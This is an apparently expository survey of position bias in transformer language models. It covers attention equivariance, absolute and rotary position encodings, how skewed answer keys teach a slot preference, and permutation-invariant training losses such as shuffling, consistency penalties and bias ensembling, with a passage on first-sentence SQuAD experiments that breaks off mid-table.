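# Position bias in transformer language models and permutation-invariant training losses

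## How a transformer registers the order of its input

A language model has position bias when the position of a piece of text affects a prediction that should depend only on the text's content. Multiple-choice questions are convenient for detecting it, because the order of the options usually carries no information about which one is right. One question in CSQA, a benchmark of commonsense questions, is "Most items in retail stores are what even when they are on sale?" The options, from A to E, are "overpriced", "purchase", "expensive", "park" and "buying". *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and InstructGPT, both gave answers to this question that depended on the order of the options. The two leading candidates were "overpriced" and "expensive".

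The smallest possible reordering swaps two options. Suppose a model answers A, "overpriced", and that option then swaps places with C, "expensive". A model that chooses by content now answers C. If it answers A again, it has switched to "expensive", although only the order of the options has changed.

Swaps this small affect real models, even when the correct option stays in place. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) tested questions where D was always correct and swapped only options A and B. This changed the models' answers significantly, except for GPT-4's on two benchmarks where its accuracy was already high. The problem has persisted, and in October 2026 Ok, Park and Lee (2026) measured order-dependent answers across 41 models with downloadable weights in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*.

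### Attention without positions

All these models are transformers, the neural-network design used in nearly every current language model. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d learned numbers. The embeddings of N tokens, stacked as rows, form the N × d input matrix X.

The network's layers then mix information between the rows by self-attention. Each layer multiplies X by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token: Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of query i with every key and divides by √d. A softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides each by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The new vector for token i is the average of all the values under those weights. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms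 in Neural Networks* (2026) writes the whole operation in one line:

Attn(X) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Transformers come in two main kinds. In an encoder, such as BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), every token attends to every other token. In a decoder, such as GPT or Llama, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens.

Nothing in the attention formula refers to a row's number. Let Π be a permutation matrix, so that ΠX holds the rows of X in another order. The queries, keys and values then reorder in the same way, and for an encoder

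Attn(ΠX) = softmax(ΠQKᵀΠᵀ/√d) ΠV

= Π softmax(QKᵀ/√d) ΠᵀΠV = Π Attn(X).

The step to the second line, which *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) also sets out, uses two facts. Softmax works on each row of scores separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result. ΠᵀΠ is the identity matrix, because undoing a reordering restores the original. A map with this property is called permutation-equivariant. Reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way, so each token keeps the same output vector.

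In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that only two components of a transformer carry order, the position encoding and the attention mask, which determines which tokens each token can attend to. Feed-forward layers, projections and layer normalisation give a token the same result wherever it appears. An encoder with neither a position encoding nor a restrictive mask therefore treats a sentence as a bag of words, so "dog bites man" is the same input as "man bites dog".

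In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained encoders to fill in masked words and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Perplexity was 4.06 with learned position vectors and 147.18 without any position signal. Decoders did almost as well without the signal as with it, since they can infer from their mask how many tokens came before. An encoder therefore needs position information to process a sentence, and the same information also marks each option's place in a list.

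### Absolute and rotary position encodings

BERT learns one vector for each position in the sequence and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. (It also adds a vector that marks which of two text segments the token belongs to.) If the rows of X are the token embeddings and the rows of P are the position vectors, both in sequence order, the network receives X + P.

When someone reorders the text, the tokens move and the place vectors stay, so the network receives ΠX + P. Equivariance would require Π(X + P), which equals ΠX + ΠP. The two differ by P − ΠP, and that is zero only if the places that traded tokens have identical vectors. Another way to write the reordered input is

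ΠX + P = Π(X + ΠᵀP).

Shuffling the options has the same effect as leaving them in place and shuffling their position vectors, apart from a relabelling of rows. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, trace the bias to this effect. They explain that a question and its reordered copy contain the same tokens, but the option tokens have different position encodings, which change the attention scores.

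The change is visible in a single score. In the first layer the vector of token i is wᵢ + pᵢ, word plus place. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, multiply out its attention score αᵢⱼ with token j and get four terms:

√d · αᵢⱼ = (wᵢW_Q)(wⱼW_K)ᵀ + (wᵢW_Q)(pⱼW_K)ᵀ + (pᵢW_Q)(wⱼW_K)ᵀ + (pᵢW_Q)(pⱼW_K)ᵀ

The first term compares two words, and its value stays the same wherever those words appear. The two middle terms each compare a word with a position, so swapping the options changes which words are paired with which positions. The last term compares two positions and doesn't depend on the words, so it adds the same amount to the score between, say, positions 1 and 12 in every text.

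In a trained BERT, Ke and colleagues found the two middle terms nearly uniform, so absolute position affects first-layer attention mostly through the term that doesn't depend on content. From the second layer on, the expansion no longer separates word from position because the two have mixed. They also worried about the special token that BERT puts at the start of every input, whose final vector serves as a summary of the whole text. Many attention heads favour nearby tokens, which could tilt that summary towards the first few words. Their redesign dropped the middle terms, gave positions their own projection matrices and exempted the start token from ordinary position scores. Together the changes raised BERT's average on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, from 82.96 to 84.47.

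Most newer models use rotary encodings, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. Nothing is added to the embedding here. Instead the layer rotates each query and each key by an angle proportional to its place. If R is the rotation for one step, a query q at place i and a key k at place j give the score

(Rⁱq)ᵀ(Rʲk) = qᵀRʲ⁻ⁱk,

which depends on the offset j − i and on neither place by itself. The values stay unrotated. In practice R splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair at its own speed, from one radian per token for the fastest to about 1/10,000 of a radian for the slowest in the standard setting.

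If a query and a key each have length 1 in one such pair and point in the same direction before rotation, their contribution to the score is the cosine of the angle between them after rotation. For the fastest pair, this is −0.99 at a distance of three tokens and +0.96 at six, while for the slowest it is practically 1 at both distances. Moving an option by three tokens can therefore reverse the sign of one part of the score and leave another part almost unchanged.

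Rotary encodings preserve symmetry under shifts, so moving the entire text ten places along changes no score. Absolute encodings leave no non-trivial symmetry, as *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) points out. Swapping two options, however, changes their distances to the question and to the other options, so rotary encodings do not protect against order effects. An older comparison on a different task, recognising names in text, is consistent with this. In *Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification* (2023), BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 90.66% to 88.35% at later positions, and that of a BERT variant with rotary encodings fell from 85.3% to 81.3%.

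The encoding makes many position preferences possible, and training determines which of them a model acquires, so the direction of the bias can't be predicted from the encoding alone. Su and colleagues claimed that attention decays with distance, which would favour the option closest to where the model forms its answer. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that this decay is not guaranteed. For any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that receives the most attention at exactly that distance, and with random queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance. In Gemma 7B, a decoder from Google, they also found attention heads that work purely by offset, such as one that always attends to the previous token.

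Some encoders also register order by restricting attention to nearby tokens in some layers. ModernBERT, the rotary encoder presented in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), lets all tokens attend to one another only in every third layer. The other layers use a sliding window of 128 tokens, so two options in a long list may interact directly in those layers if they are neighbours but not if they are far apart.

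### Slots and contents

An output layer, or head, at the end of the network turns vectors into an answer. To describe what the head does, it helps to distinguish an option's slot from its content. The slot is the option's place in the list (first or second, A or B). The content is the option's text, regardless of its slot.

For classification Devlin and colleagues take the final vector C of the special start token and multiply it by a matrix W with one row per label; softmax(CWᵀ) gives the probabilities. For five-option questions the obvious labels are A to E, and each row of W then belongs to a slot. Suppose such a head gives the retail question the probabilities 0.50, 0.10, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05. After "overpriced" and "expensive" swap places, the right output is 0.30, 0.10, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05. The numbers over slots have to move, precisely so that the numbers over contents can stand still.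 If π(j) is the slot where order π places content j, the requirement is that

P(content j | order π) = P(slot π(j) | order π)

has the same value for every order π. Guda and colleagues take this as the definition of an unbiased model, and it applies to wrong options as much as to the right one. Probabilities that meet it are permutation-invariant over contents.

An encoder without position encodings would fail here because its start token would have the same final vector for every order of its input. Its five outputs would not change after the swap, so it would assign 0.50 to "expensive". *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026), which describes an encoder built for such decisions, notes that to answer with a letter, a model has to bind the letter to the option text beside it. Without position information, the model cannot tell which text is beside which letter. A slot-indexed head therefore needs the same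 information that produces the bias, so removing that information does not solve the problem.

Some output heads depend less on input order. For SWAG, a benchmark where the model picks the most likely continuation of a sentence, Devlin and colleagues ran each candidate through BERT in a separate input and compared the resulting scores, so the candidates had no order. Laya, a recent encoder for multiple-choice decisions, keeps all options in one input but puts a marker in front of each. A shared scorer then converts the vector at each marker into a score. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) found no position parameters above Laya's encoder and reasoned that any effect of an option's position must come through the encoder's rotary positions. A comment in Laya's code records such an effect, with five identical options receiving scores spread by 3.59.

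### How training creates the bias

So far position is only available to the model. Training makes it useful whenever the correct answers are not spread evenly over the slots.

Consider four-option questions in which 40% of the correct answers sit in slot A and 20% in each of the other three. The usual training objective is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that ignores its input and spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 4 = 1.386. If it learns only the frequencies, and outputs 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for every question, its average loss is

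−0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.2 = 1.332.

The model lowers its loss by 0.054 without using the text of the questions, and gradient descent finds this improvement early. If each slot has an adjustable constant in its score, the gradient of the loss with respect to that constant is the slot's predicted probability minus its actual frequency. At the start, that is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15 for A and +0.05 for each of the others, so the first updates raise A's constant and lower the rest. This effect has the same direction on average in every batch, whereas evidence from content differs from question to question. It stops once A's constant exceeds the others by ln 2, or about 0.69.

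Learning to use the content does not remove the tilt. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction on such data adds 0.69 to the log-odds that the content supports. This also improves accuracy on a test set with the same uneven answers, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the tilt.

Swapping the order of the options exposes the model's tilt toward slot A, but mostly when the options are close. Suppose the content favours "expensive" over "overpriced" by 0.4, and the tilt adds 0.69 to whichever word is in slot A. With "overpriced" in slot A, the model answers "overpriced" by a margin of 0.29. After the swap, "expensive" has both advantages and wins by 1.09, so the model has answered A both times. If the content favoured "expensive" by 2, the model would answer "expensive" in either order.

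This fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture that order sensitivity requires both uncertainty between the top candidates and a preference for certain positions. Ok and colleagues have since tested the role of uncertainty. They found that the gap in probability between a model's top two options distinguished questions whose answers changed from those whose answers stayed the same, with a median AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It is still not known whether the uncertainty causes the changes.

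When a model can use almost none of the content as evidence, an option's position alone can determine its choice. Khan and L gave the English-language version of Laya a support message in Bengali about a server error during image uploads, with the options "billing", "technical" and "other". Across three rotations of the list, it chose "billing", then "technical", then "other". We would expect this sequence from a model that always chose the same position, whichever option was there.

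Balancing the answer key removes the gain from using position in the toy example, but not in every case. Suppose history questions have 40% of their answers in A and 10% in B, while science questions have the reverse. The totals for A and B are equal, but a model that can distinguish history from science can still use position to improve its predictions. A fixed list of labels ties position to content even more closely. If a dataset always offers "billing", "technical" and "other" in that order, "billing" is always in the first slot, so the loss is the same whether a model uses the word or its position. Laya's training scripts list options in a fixed order unless the user turns shuffling on, and according to their documentation, the model can learn a position prior as a result.

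### Position preference, letter preference and order sensitivity

The term "position bias" often covers three different effects. With a position preference, the model favours a particular slot regardless of its content. With a letter preference, or letter prior, it favours a label such as "A" regardless of the content attached to it. Order sensitivity means that the model chooses different content when the list is reordered.

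Position preference and letter preference are hard to tell apart in ordinary questions, where A is always first. Khan and L separated them by giving Laya options with identical descriptions and assigning the letters to slots at random. Laya's answers were uneven across slots after averaging over letters, which shows a position preference, and uneven across letters after averaging over slots, which shows a letter preference.

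A model is order-sensitive if reordering the options changes which content it picks, so counting the letters it picks is misleading. The table shows two hypothetical models under the three cyclic orderings of three options, which together put each content in each slot exactly once.

| Order shown as A, B, C | A model fixed on "overpriced" answers | A model fixed on the letter A chooses |
|---|---|---|
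| overpriced, expensive, buying | A | overpriced |
| buying, overpriced, expensive | B | buying |
| expensive, buying, overpriced | C | expensive |

The first model gives three different letters but always chooses the same answer, while the second always gives the same letter and so chooses a different answer each time. Ok and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of questions for which the chosen content differs between at least two of the orders tested, so answering "A" every time counts as a flip.

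Preference and sensitivity can also occur separately. A model may lean towards the first slot on some questions and the last on others, so its answers flip often even though the totals per slot look even. The tilt of 0.69 in the toy example causes no flips on a test where the content always favours one answer by more than that, but the preference is still there and will show on harder questions.

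The flip rate depends on how many orders a test includes, because adding orders can reveal more flips but never remove any. Five options have 5 cyclic orderings but 120 possible orderings. In Khan and L's tests of Laya, trying two random orders caught 77% of the unstable questions with three options, 56% of those with five, and 48% of those with twelve. Those tests counted a question as unstable if its answer changed anywhere in a set of only three, five or six orders.

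## Training losses that treat every option order alike

If a model learns to use position because correct answers appear more often in some slots than others, one remedy is a training loss that gives every order of the options equal weight. The four main ways to build one are to average the loss over orders, to average the predictions over orders and then compute the loss, to penalise disagreement between predictions for different orders, and to score each option separately so that order has no effect.

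Let x be a question with K options, a* the content of its correct option, and σ one of the K! orders of the options. Let p(a | x, σ) be the probability that a model assigns to content a when the options appear in order σ. A permutation-invariant model assigns each content the same probability in every order. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a weaker condition, that the most probable content is the same in every order, which is equivalent to a flip rate of zero over all K! orders.

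*Permutation Invariant Training of Deep Models for Speaker-Independent Multi-talker Speech Separation* (Yu, Kolbæk and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar name for a method of separating overlapping voices. Its loss tries every matching of the network's outputs to the target voices and keeps the one with the least error. Multiple choice needs no such matching because the label already identifies the correct content, and the order of the input varies instead.

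### Averaging the loss and averaging the prediction

The log loss in order σ is −ln p(a* | x, σ). Its average over all orders is the shuffling loss:

L_shuffle = −(1/K!) Σ_σ ln p(a* | x, σ)

Option shuffling avoids computing every term of this sum by drawing one random order each time a question comes up and taking a gradient step on the loss in that order. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) showed in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that such steps are unbiased, meaning that their average over the random draws is the gradient of the full sum. Their result covers any group, a set of transformations that one can chain together and undo, such as the rotations of an image or the reorderings of K options.

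An answer key can be balanced overall and still favor different slots for different subjects, which gives a model an incentive to use position to predict the answer. Randomly shuffling the options also removes this incentive, because the correct option is then equally likely to be in any slot for every subject.

The alternative is to average the probabilities first and take the logarithm afterwards, which gives the pooled loss:

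L_pooled = −ln [ (1/K!) Σ_σ p(a* | x, σ) ]

Suppose a question has two options, and the model assigns the correct content a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. The shuffling loss is (0.105 + 1.204)/2 = 0.655. The average probability across the two orders is 0.6, so the pooled loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511.

The shuffling loss is never the smaller of the two, because the function −ln is convex (its graph curves upwards) and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average. The two losses are equal only if the correct content has the same probability in every order. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues apply this inequality in *Janossy Pooling* (2018) to networks that average their output over all orderings of the input. Such an average is always permutation-invariant, but it usually takes too much computation. They point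 out that training on one random order at a time minimises an upper bound on the loss of the average.

The gap between the two losses measures disagreement. If the probabilities are not too far apart, a second-order expansion gives

L_shuffle ≈ L_pooled + Var_σ p(a* | x, σ) / (2 · mean²).

In the example, the variance is 0.09 because both probabilities lie 0.3 from their mean. The formula gives a gap of 0.125, and the true gap is 0.144. Option shuffling therefore implicitly penalizes variation across orders. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier proof of the same connection for kernel classifiers, a simpler class of models.

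The pooled loss has no such penalty. It is 0.511 both for a model that gives the correct content a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, and for a model that gives it 0.6 in both. Raising the 0.3 by 0.01 lowers the shuffling loss by about 0.016, while raising the 0.9 by the same amount lowers it by about 0.006. Either change lowers the pooled loss by about 0.008, so the pooled loss provides a weaker gradient for improving the worse order.

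A model trained on the pooled loss may therefore work well only if its outputs are still averaged after training. Lyle and colleagues saw this in a network that classified rotated pictures of clothing. They trained it on averages over a few random rotations, and its loss on individual rotations rose during training, while the loss of the averaged output was low.

### What group averaging proves

Both losses are permutation-invariant because they sum over all option orders, so the order in which the dataset lists the options doesn't affect them. The model's answers can still depend on the order. The model in the example has a shuffling loss of 0.655 whichever order comes first, but it changes its answer when the options swap places.

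In the ideal case, minimising the shuffling loss produces an invariant model. If a model's probability for the correct content varies with option order, replacing its prediction in every order with its average over all orders lowers the loss, by Jensen's inequality, so the original model was not the minimiser. This argument requires two conditions that real training does not meet: the model must be able to represent the averaged prediction, and training must reach the minimum over all questions rather than over a finite sample.

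Lyle and colleagues prove that the minimiser is invariant for linear models with a strictly convex loss, but stress that no such result holds for neural networks in general. In one experiment, they trained networks on handwritten digits with random quarter turns. As the networks' outputs became stable under rotation of new digits, they became less stable under rotation of clothing pictures. Although the experiment used images, it suggests that a model trained on exam questions with shuffled options could still be order-sensitive on other inputs, such as customer messages.

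Some sensitivity can remain on familiar data too. Murphy and colleagues note that a model trained on random orders still depends on order after any finite number of steps. They trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, to predict the variance of ten integers listed in random order. Its typical error was 1.43 when it read each test list once, and 1.20 when they averaged its predictions over 20 orders. The difference was no larger than the standard deviation between training runs, so any remaining sensitivity to order was small in this experiment.

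Liu and colleagues found that reshuffling the options in multiple-choice questions during training had little effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder from Alibaba, on 891,107 examples, and spread the correct options evenly over the positions in every version of the training data. They compared this baseline with a model that saw each question's options in a new random order in every epoch, or pass through the data. Because the baseline already had a balanced answer key, the comparison measures only what repeated reshuffling adds and doesn't show whether shuffling helps when the key is skewed.

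What the theory does establish is a gain in statistical efficiency. Chen and colleagues consider any quantity that depends on both the question and the order, such as a loss or a gradient. If reordering leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, its variance splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the order-averages + average variance across orders.

Averaging over orders removes the second part of the variance and leaves the mean unchanged. In the two-order example, the loss is 0.105 or 1.204 depending on the order, which alone contributes a variance of 0.30. Drawing one order per step leaves that variance in each step.

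Shuffling the options does not always preserve the data. An option such as "both A and B" refers to other options by their letters, so shuffling can make a correct answer wrong. Chen and colleagues extend their analysis to transformations that only roughly preserve the data, and find that averaging over them still lowers variance but adds a systematic error. Averaging therefore helps overall only when the reduction in variance outweighs that error.

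Lyle and colleagues prove that, for any convex loss, averaging a model's outputs at test time over a group of transformations, such as all option orders, gives an expected loss no higher than using one random transformation. They recommend averaging even for models trained with random transformations. The proof covers log loss, which is convex, but not accuracy, which isn't. For example, if a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.7 in one order and 0.1 in the other, it is right half the time, with a mean log loss of 1.330. Averaging gives the correct option a probability of 0.4, which lowers the log loss to 0.916 but makes the prediction wrong every time.

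### Penalising disagreement

With ordinary labels, the log loss on a question depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct option's content, so some order effects don't change the loss. Suppose a question has three options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 in every order and the remaining 0.6 to whichever wrong option comes earlier in the list. The model's answer switches between the two wrong options as the order changes, but its loss is always 0.916.

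A consistency penalty covers all contents. One form averages a divergence D, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, over pairs of orders:

L_cons = average over σ, σ′ of D[ p(· | x, σ), p(· | x, σ′) ]

Another form is the variance across orders, averaged over contents:

L_var = (1/K) Σ_a Var_σ p(a | x, σ)

Guda and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a loss of this second kind. In the two-option example, L_var is 0.09, because the wrong content's probabilities, 0.1 and 0.7, have the same variance as the correct content's. A trainer can estimate L_var without using all K! orders, because half the squared difference between the same content's probabilities under two independently drawn orders is an unbiased estimate of the variance. Murphy and colleagues had already suggested penalising the squared difference between the outputs for two sampled orders.

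The best-known divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)]. It has no upper limit, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. For the two predictions in the example, it is 0.79 in one direction and 1.03 in the other. *PACT* (2026), a method for tuning models that answer with a single token, instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two predictions from their midpoint. It is 0.205 in the example and can never exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With this loss, neither order's prediction is the fixed target for the other, and a confidently wrong prediction in one order cannot produce an unbounded gradient.

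None of these penalties directly measures flips, where reordering the options changes the model's answer. If the correct one of two options gets a probability of 0.51 in one order and 0.49 in the other, the answer flips but the variance is only 0.0001. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55, the answer stays the same but the variance is 0.04, which is 400 times as large. The penalty can therefore fall while the flip rate barely changes, especially on close questions.

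A consistency penalty's more serious weakness is that it contains no information about which answer is right. The table compares several models on a two-option question.

| Probability of the correct content in the two orders | Shuffling loss | Pooled loss | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.655 | 0.511 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (uniform guessing) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
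| 0.01 and 0.01 (the same wrong answer) | 4.605 | 4.605 | 0 |

Uniform guessing has zero variance, and so does a model that picks the same wrong content every time, perhaps because it always chooses the longest option. Training on the penalty alone does not push a model out of either state. Guda and colleagues noticed the problem with uniform guessing and added a term that lowers the entropy of the predictions, which makes the model favor one option. This rules out uniform guessing, but a model that is certain of a wrong answer also has zero entropy. Because the method uses no labels, it has to rely on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

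Training on labels rules out both trivial solutions, provided that the penalty doesn't outweigh the label loss. Suppose the objective is the shuffling loss plus λ times the variance. The inconsistent model in the first row has a loss of 0.655 + 0.09λ and uniform guessing has a loss of 0.693, so guessing has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.43. The consistent model in the second row has a lower loss than both at any weight, but training may not find it on a hard question. *Zuse* (2026) presents a model for choosing among options in 27 European languages, trained with the log loss on labels and a penalty for disagreement between an example and a shuffled copy. The developers keep the weights of the two terms secret, so outsiders can't tell how strong the penalty is.

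A model can also learn from a target that does not depend on option order. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) trained small encoders to reproduce a large model's average prediction over all orders. Consistency across orders does not ensure accuracy, however. On reading-comprehension questions with four options, one encoder's sensitivity to order was 0.05, compared with 0.67 for the large model in single orders, but its accuracy was 26.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

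### Scoring each option separately

The remaining construction changes what the model computes. A shared function s gives each option a score from the question and that option's text alone, and a softmax compares the scores:

p(a | x) = exp s(x, a) / Σ_b exp s(x, b)

The order σ does not appear in the formula. Reordering the options only rearranges the terms of the sum, so the probabilities are permutation-invariant before and after training, on any kind of question. None of the other constructions guarantees this for the trained model. Permutation averaging gives exact invariance at test time, but only if it covers all K! orders.

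Built-in invariance can also protect against overfitting. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to name household objects from three-dimensional scans, each given as a list of points in arbitrary order. A network with an ordinary fully connected layer misclassified 0.2% of the training scans and 65% of the test scans. A network that combined the points without regard to order misclassified 24% of the training scans and 24.5% of the test scans.

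A model that encodes options separately can't compare them while it reads them. For the question "Which of these numbers is the largest?", a score for "47" is of little use unless the model knows the other options. The same problem arises with "None of the above". Liu and colleagues found that encoding options separately lowered average accuracy substantially. However, they encoded each option apart from the question as well as from the other options, and the drop may come partly from that additional restriction. When Devlin and colleagues tested BERT on SWAG, the model read each candidate together with its context, so it lost only the comparison between candidates.

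Researchers do not always distinguish an invariant loss from an invariant model. In *Measuring and Improving BERT's Mathematical Abilities by Predicting the Order of Reasoning*, Piekos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2021) use "permutation invariant losses" both for AUG, which trains on random orders, and for SEP-NC and SEP-C, which score one candidate at a time. Of the two, only SEP-C has access to the full list.

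### How many orders are enough

A list of K options has K! possible orders, a number that grows much faster than K. The K cyclic shifts of one order are the smallest set that places every option in every position equally often. However, the loss averaged over these shifts depends on the starting order, because the K! orders divide into (K − 1)! separate cycles and the average is invariant only to reorderings within the same cycle.

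| Options (K) | All orders (K!) | Cyclic orderings in one cycle | Number of different cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 24 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 8 | 5,040 |

Cyclic orderings are enough to remove position bias when each slot adds a fixed bonus to the score of the option in it. Each option occupies each slot once per cycle, so the bonuses cancel when log-probabilities are averaged over the cycle. Effects that depend on neighbouring options do not cancel. For example, option b directly follows a in three of the four rotations of a, b, c, d, but in only a quarter of all 24 orders.

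Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, make this trade-off more precise with two theorems about density estimation and regression using simple estimators that are linear in the data. The first states that a random subset of the group gives the same optimal error rate as the whole group once its size reaches roughly r/r_inv, where r is the dimension of the space of functions that the estimator can represent and r_inv is the dimension of its invariant part. For example, if the functions are weighted sums of one number per slot, r is K and r_inv is 1, since only equal weights ignore order. About K random orders, instead of K!, are then enough. The second theorem states that if the function space is rich enough, exact invariance through augmentation requires the entire group. Neither proof covers transformers, but the theorems explain how a few orders can bring most of the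 accuracy benefit and still leave some order sensitivity.

For each question in a training step, option shuffling needs one run of the model, a consistency penalty needs at least two, and separate scoring needs K short runs, one for each option. The pooled loss needs all K! orders in the same step because it averages over them before taking the logarithm. With one sampled order, it equals the shuffling loss, and with more, it gradually approaches its true value. In the two-order example, the expected loss is 0.655 with one random order and 0.583 with two independent draws, compared with 0.511 for the full average. Guda and colleagues limit the computation for their variance loss by sampling at most 24 orders for questions with more than four options.

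*PACT* measures the bias that remains after training by the improvement from averaging four option orders instead of using one, since a fully invariant model would gain nothing. For a question with K options, checking whether a cyclic average is order-sensitive takes K runs for each starting order, or K² runs for K starting orders. CLINC150, a dataset of customer requests that Liu and colleagues used, has 151 options, so this check would take 22,801 runs per question.

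## BERT trained on texts where the answers cluster in one place

Shuffling the words of a passage destroys its meaning, unlike shuffling the options of a question, which usually preserves it. Models that extract answers from passages therefore need other remedies for position bias.

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko et al., 2020) studied extractive question answering, in which a model reads a question and a passage and marks the answer in the passage. BERT gives each token one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. It scores all tokens with the same two learned vectors, so the output layer has no position-specific parameters, and any preference for a position must come from the encoder.

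### Training on first-sentence answers

Ko and colleagues started from SQuAD, a dataset with 87,599 training questions about Wikipedia passages, and kept only the 28,263 questions whose answer is in the first sentence. As a control, they drew a random sample of the same size. They tested every model on SQuAD's ordinary development set, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence.

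The main metric was F1, which here measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. BERT scored 85.06% after training on the random sample and 37.48% after training on first-sentence answers. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 76.48% to 31.20%. The model trained on first-sentence answers still had an F1 of 85.81% when the answer was in the first sentence, but only 12.12% when it was later in the text.

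Two other models had similar drops. BiDAF, an older recurrent network with attention, fell from 70.52% to 27.92%, and XLNet, a transformer that encodes relative positions, fell from 88.32% to 45.27%. BERT scored 43.14% when trained only on examples with answers in the second sentence, and 66.69% when the training answers were in the fifth sentence or later. Later sentences start at a different token in each passage, which makes it harder for a model to learn to associate them with fixed positions.

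Cutting off every training passage after its first sentence brought BERT's score back to 81.18%. The answers stayed at the same token positions, so early answers alone do not explain the collapse. A likely reason for the recovery is that the shortened passages contain no later text for the model to learn to reject.

To trace the bias through BERT's layers, Ko and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's hidden vector and the embedding of the original word. They used this similarity to gauge how much information about the word a layer preserves. In the last layer of the biased model, similarity was high for the first few tokens of a passage and then dropped. The rank correlation between similarity and the model's final scores for the tokens was much higher in the biased model than in an ordinary one, especially in the last few layers. The biased model's predictions therefore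 depended heavily on the first few words.

### Ensembling with a model of the bias

The first remedy, entropy regularisation, is meant to reduce this uneven preservation of words. It divides the last layer's similarities by their sum and rewards high entropy, which is greatest when all tokens have the same similarity. F1 rose only to 39.96%. Either the uneven similarities are more a result of the position bias than a cause of it, or the regularisation was too weak to even them out.

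A second remedy randomises the position indices. For each input, Ko and colleagues drew 384 of BERT's 512 indices and assigned them to the tokens in ascending order. This keeps the words in order but varies the gaps between their indices. F1 rose to 50.49%. The ascending order limits the method because early tokens still get low indices. The tenth token, for example, gets index 13 on average.

The most successful remedy was bias ensembling, which trains the main model together with a fixed model of the bias:

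1. Count how often the training answers fall in each sentence. These frequencies form the bias model b, which never reads the text.
2. During training, combine b with the main model's probabilities p and compute the log loss on the result: p̂ = softmax(log p + g · log b).
3. At test time, discard b and use p alone.

The weight g determines how much the bias model contributes. Ko and colleagues tried two variants, both from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019). Bias Product fixes g at 1, while in Learned-Mixin the network computes a positive g for each example.

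The gradient shows why the main model learns what position doesn't explain. For each token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score is p̂ for that token, minus 1 if the token is correct. When all answers are in the first sentence, the gradients over that sentence sum to p̂(first sentence) − 1. If the bias model already puts nearly all the probability there, the sum is close to zero, and training barely pushes the main model to favour the first sentence. But within the sentence, b gives every token the same probability, so the main model has to use the question and the text to find the right word.

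He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, derived the main model's gradient in two extreme cases that apply to any bias model. If the bias model predicts an example's label perfectly, the main model's gradient on that example is zero. If the bias model gives every label equal probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

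The strength of the bias model was decisive. Ko and colleagues set log b to 1 for tokens in the first sentence and 0 for all others, although log 1 is actually 0 and log 0 is minus infinity. With g = 1, the bias model therefore multiplies the odds of a first-sentence token by only e, about 2.7. Learned-Mixin raised g to 7.42 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1,670.

Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, 20 of them in the first sentence, and the main model has no preference yet. Without a bias model, the first sentence has a probability of 20%, and the total push towards it is 0.80. With Bias Product, the probability is 40% and the push is still 0.60. With a weight of 7.42, the probability is 99.8% and the push falls to 0.002.

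The results follow the same pattern. The table gives the F1 scores of BERT after training on first-sentence answers.

| Remedy | Answer in first sentence | Answer in later sentence | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Entropy regularisation | 86.17 | 15.72 | 39.96 |
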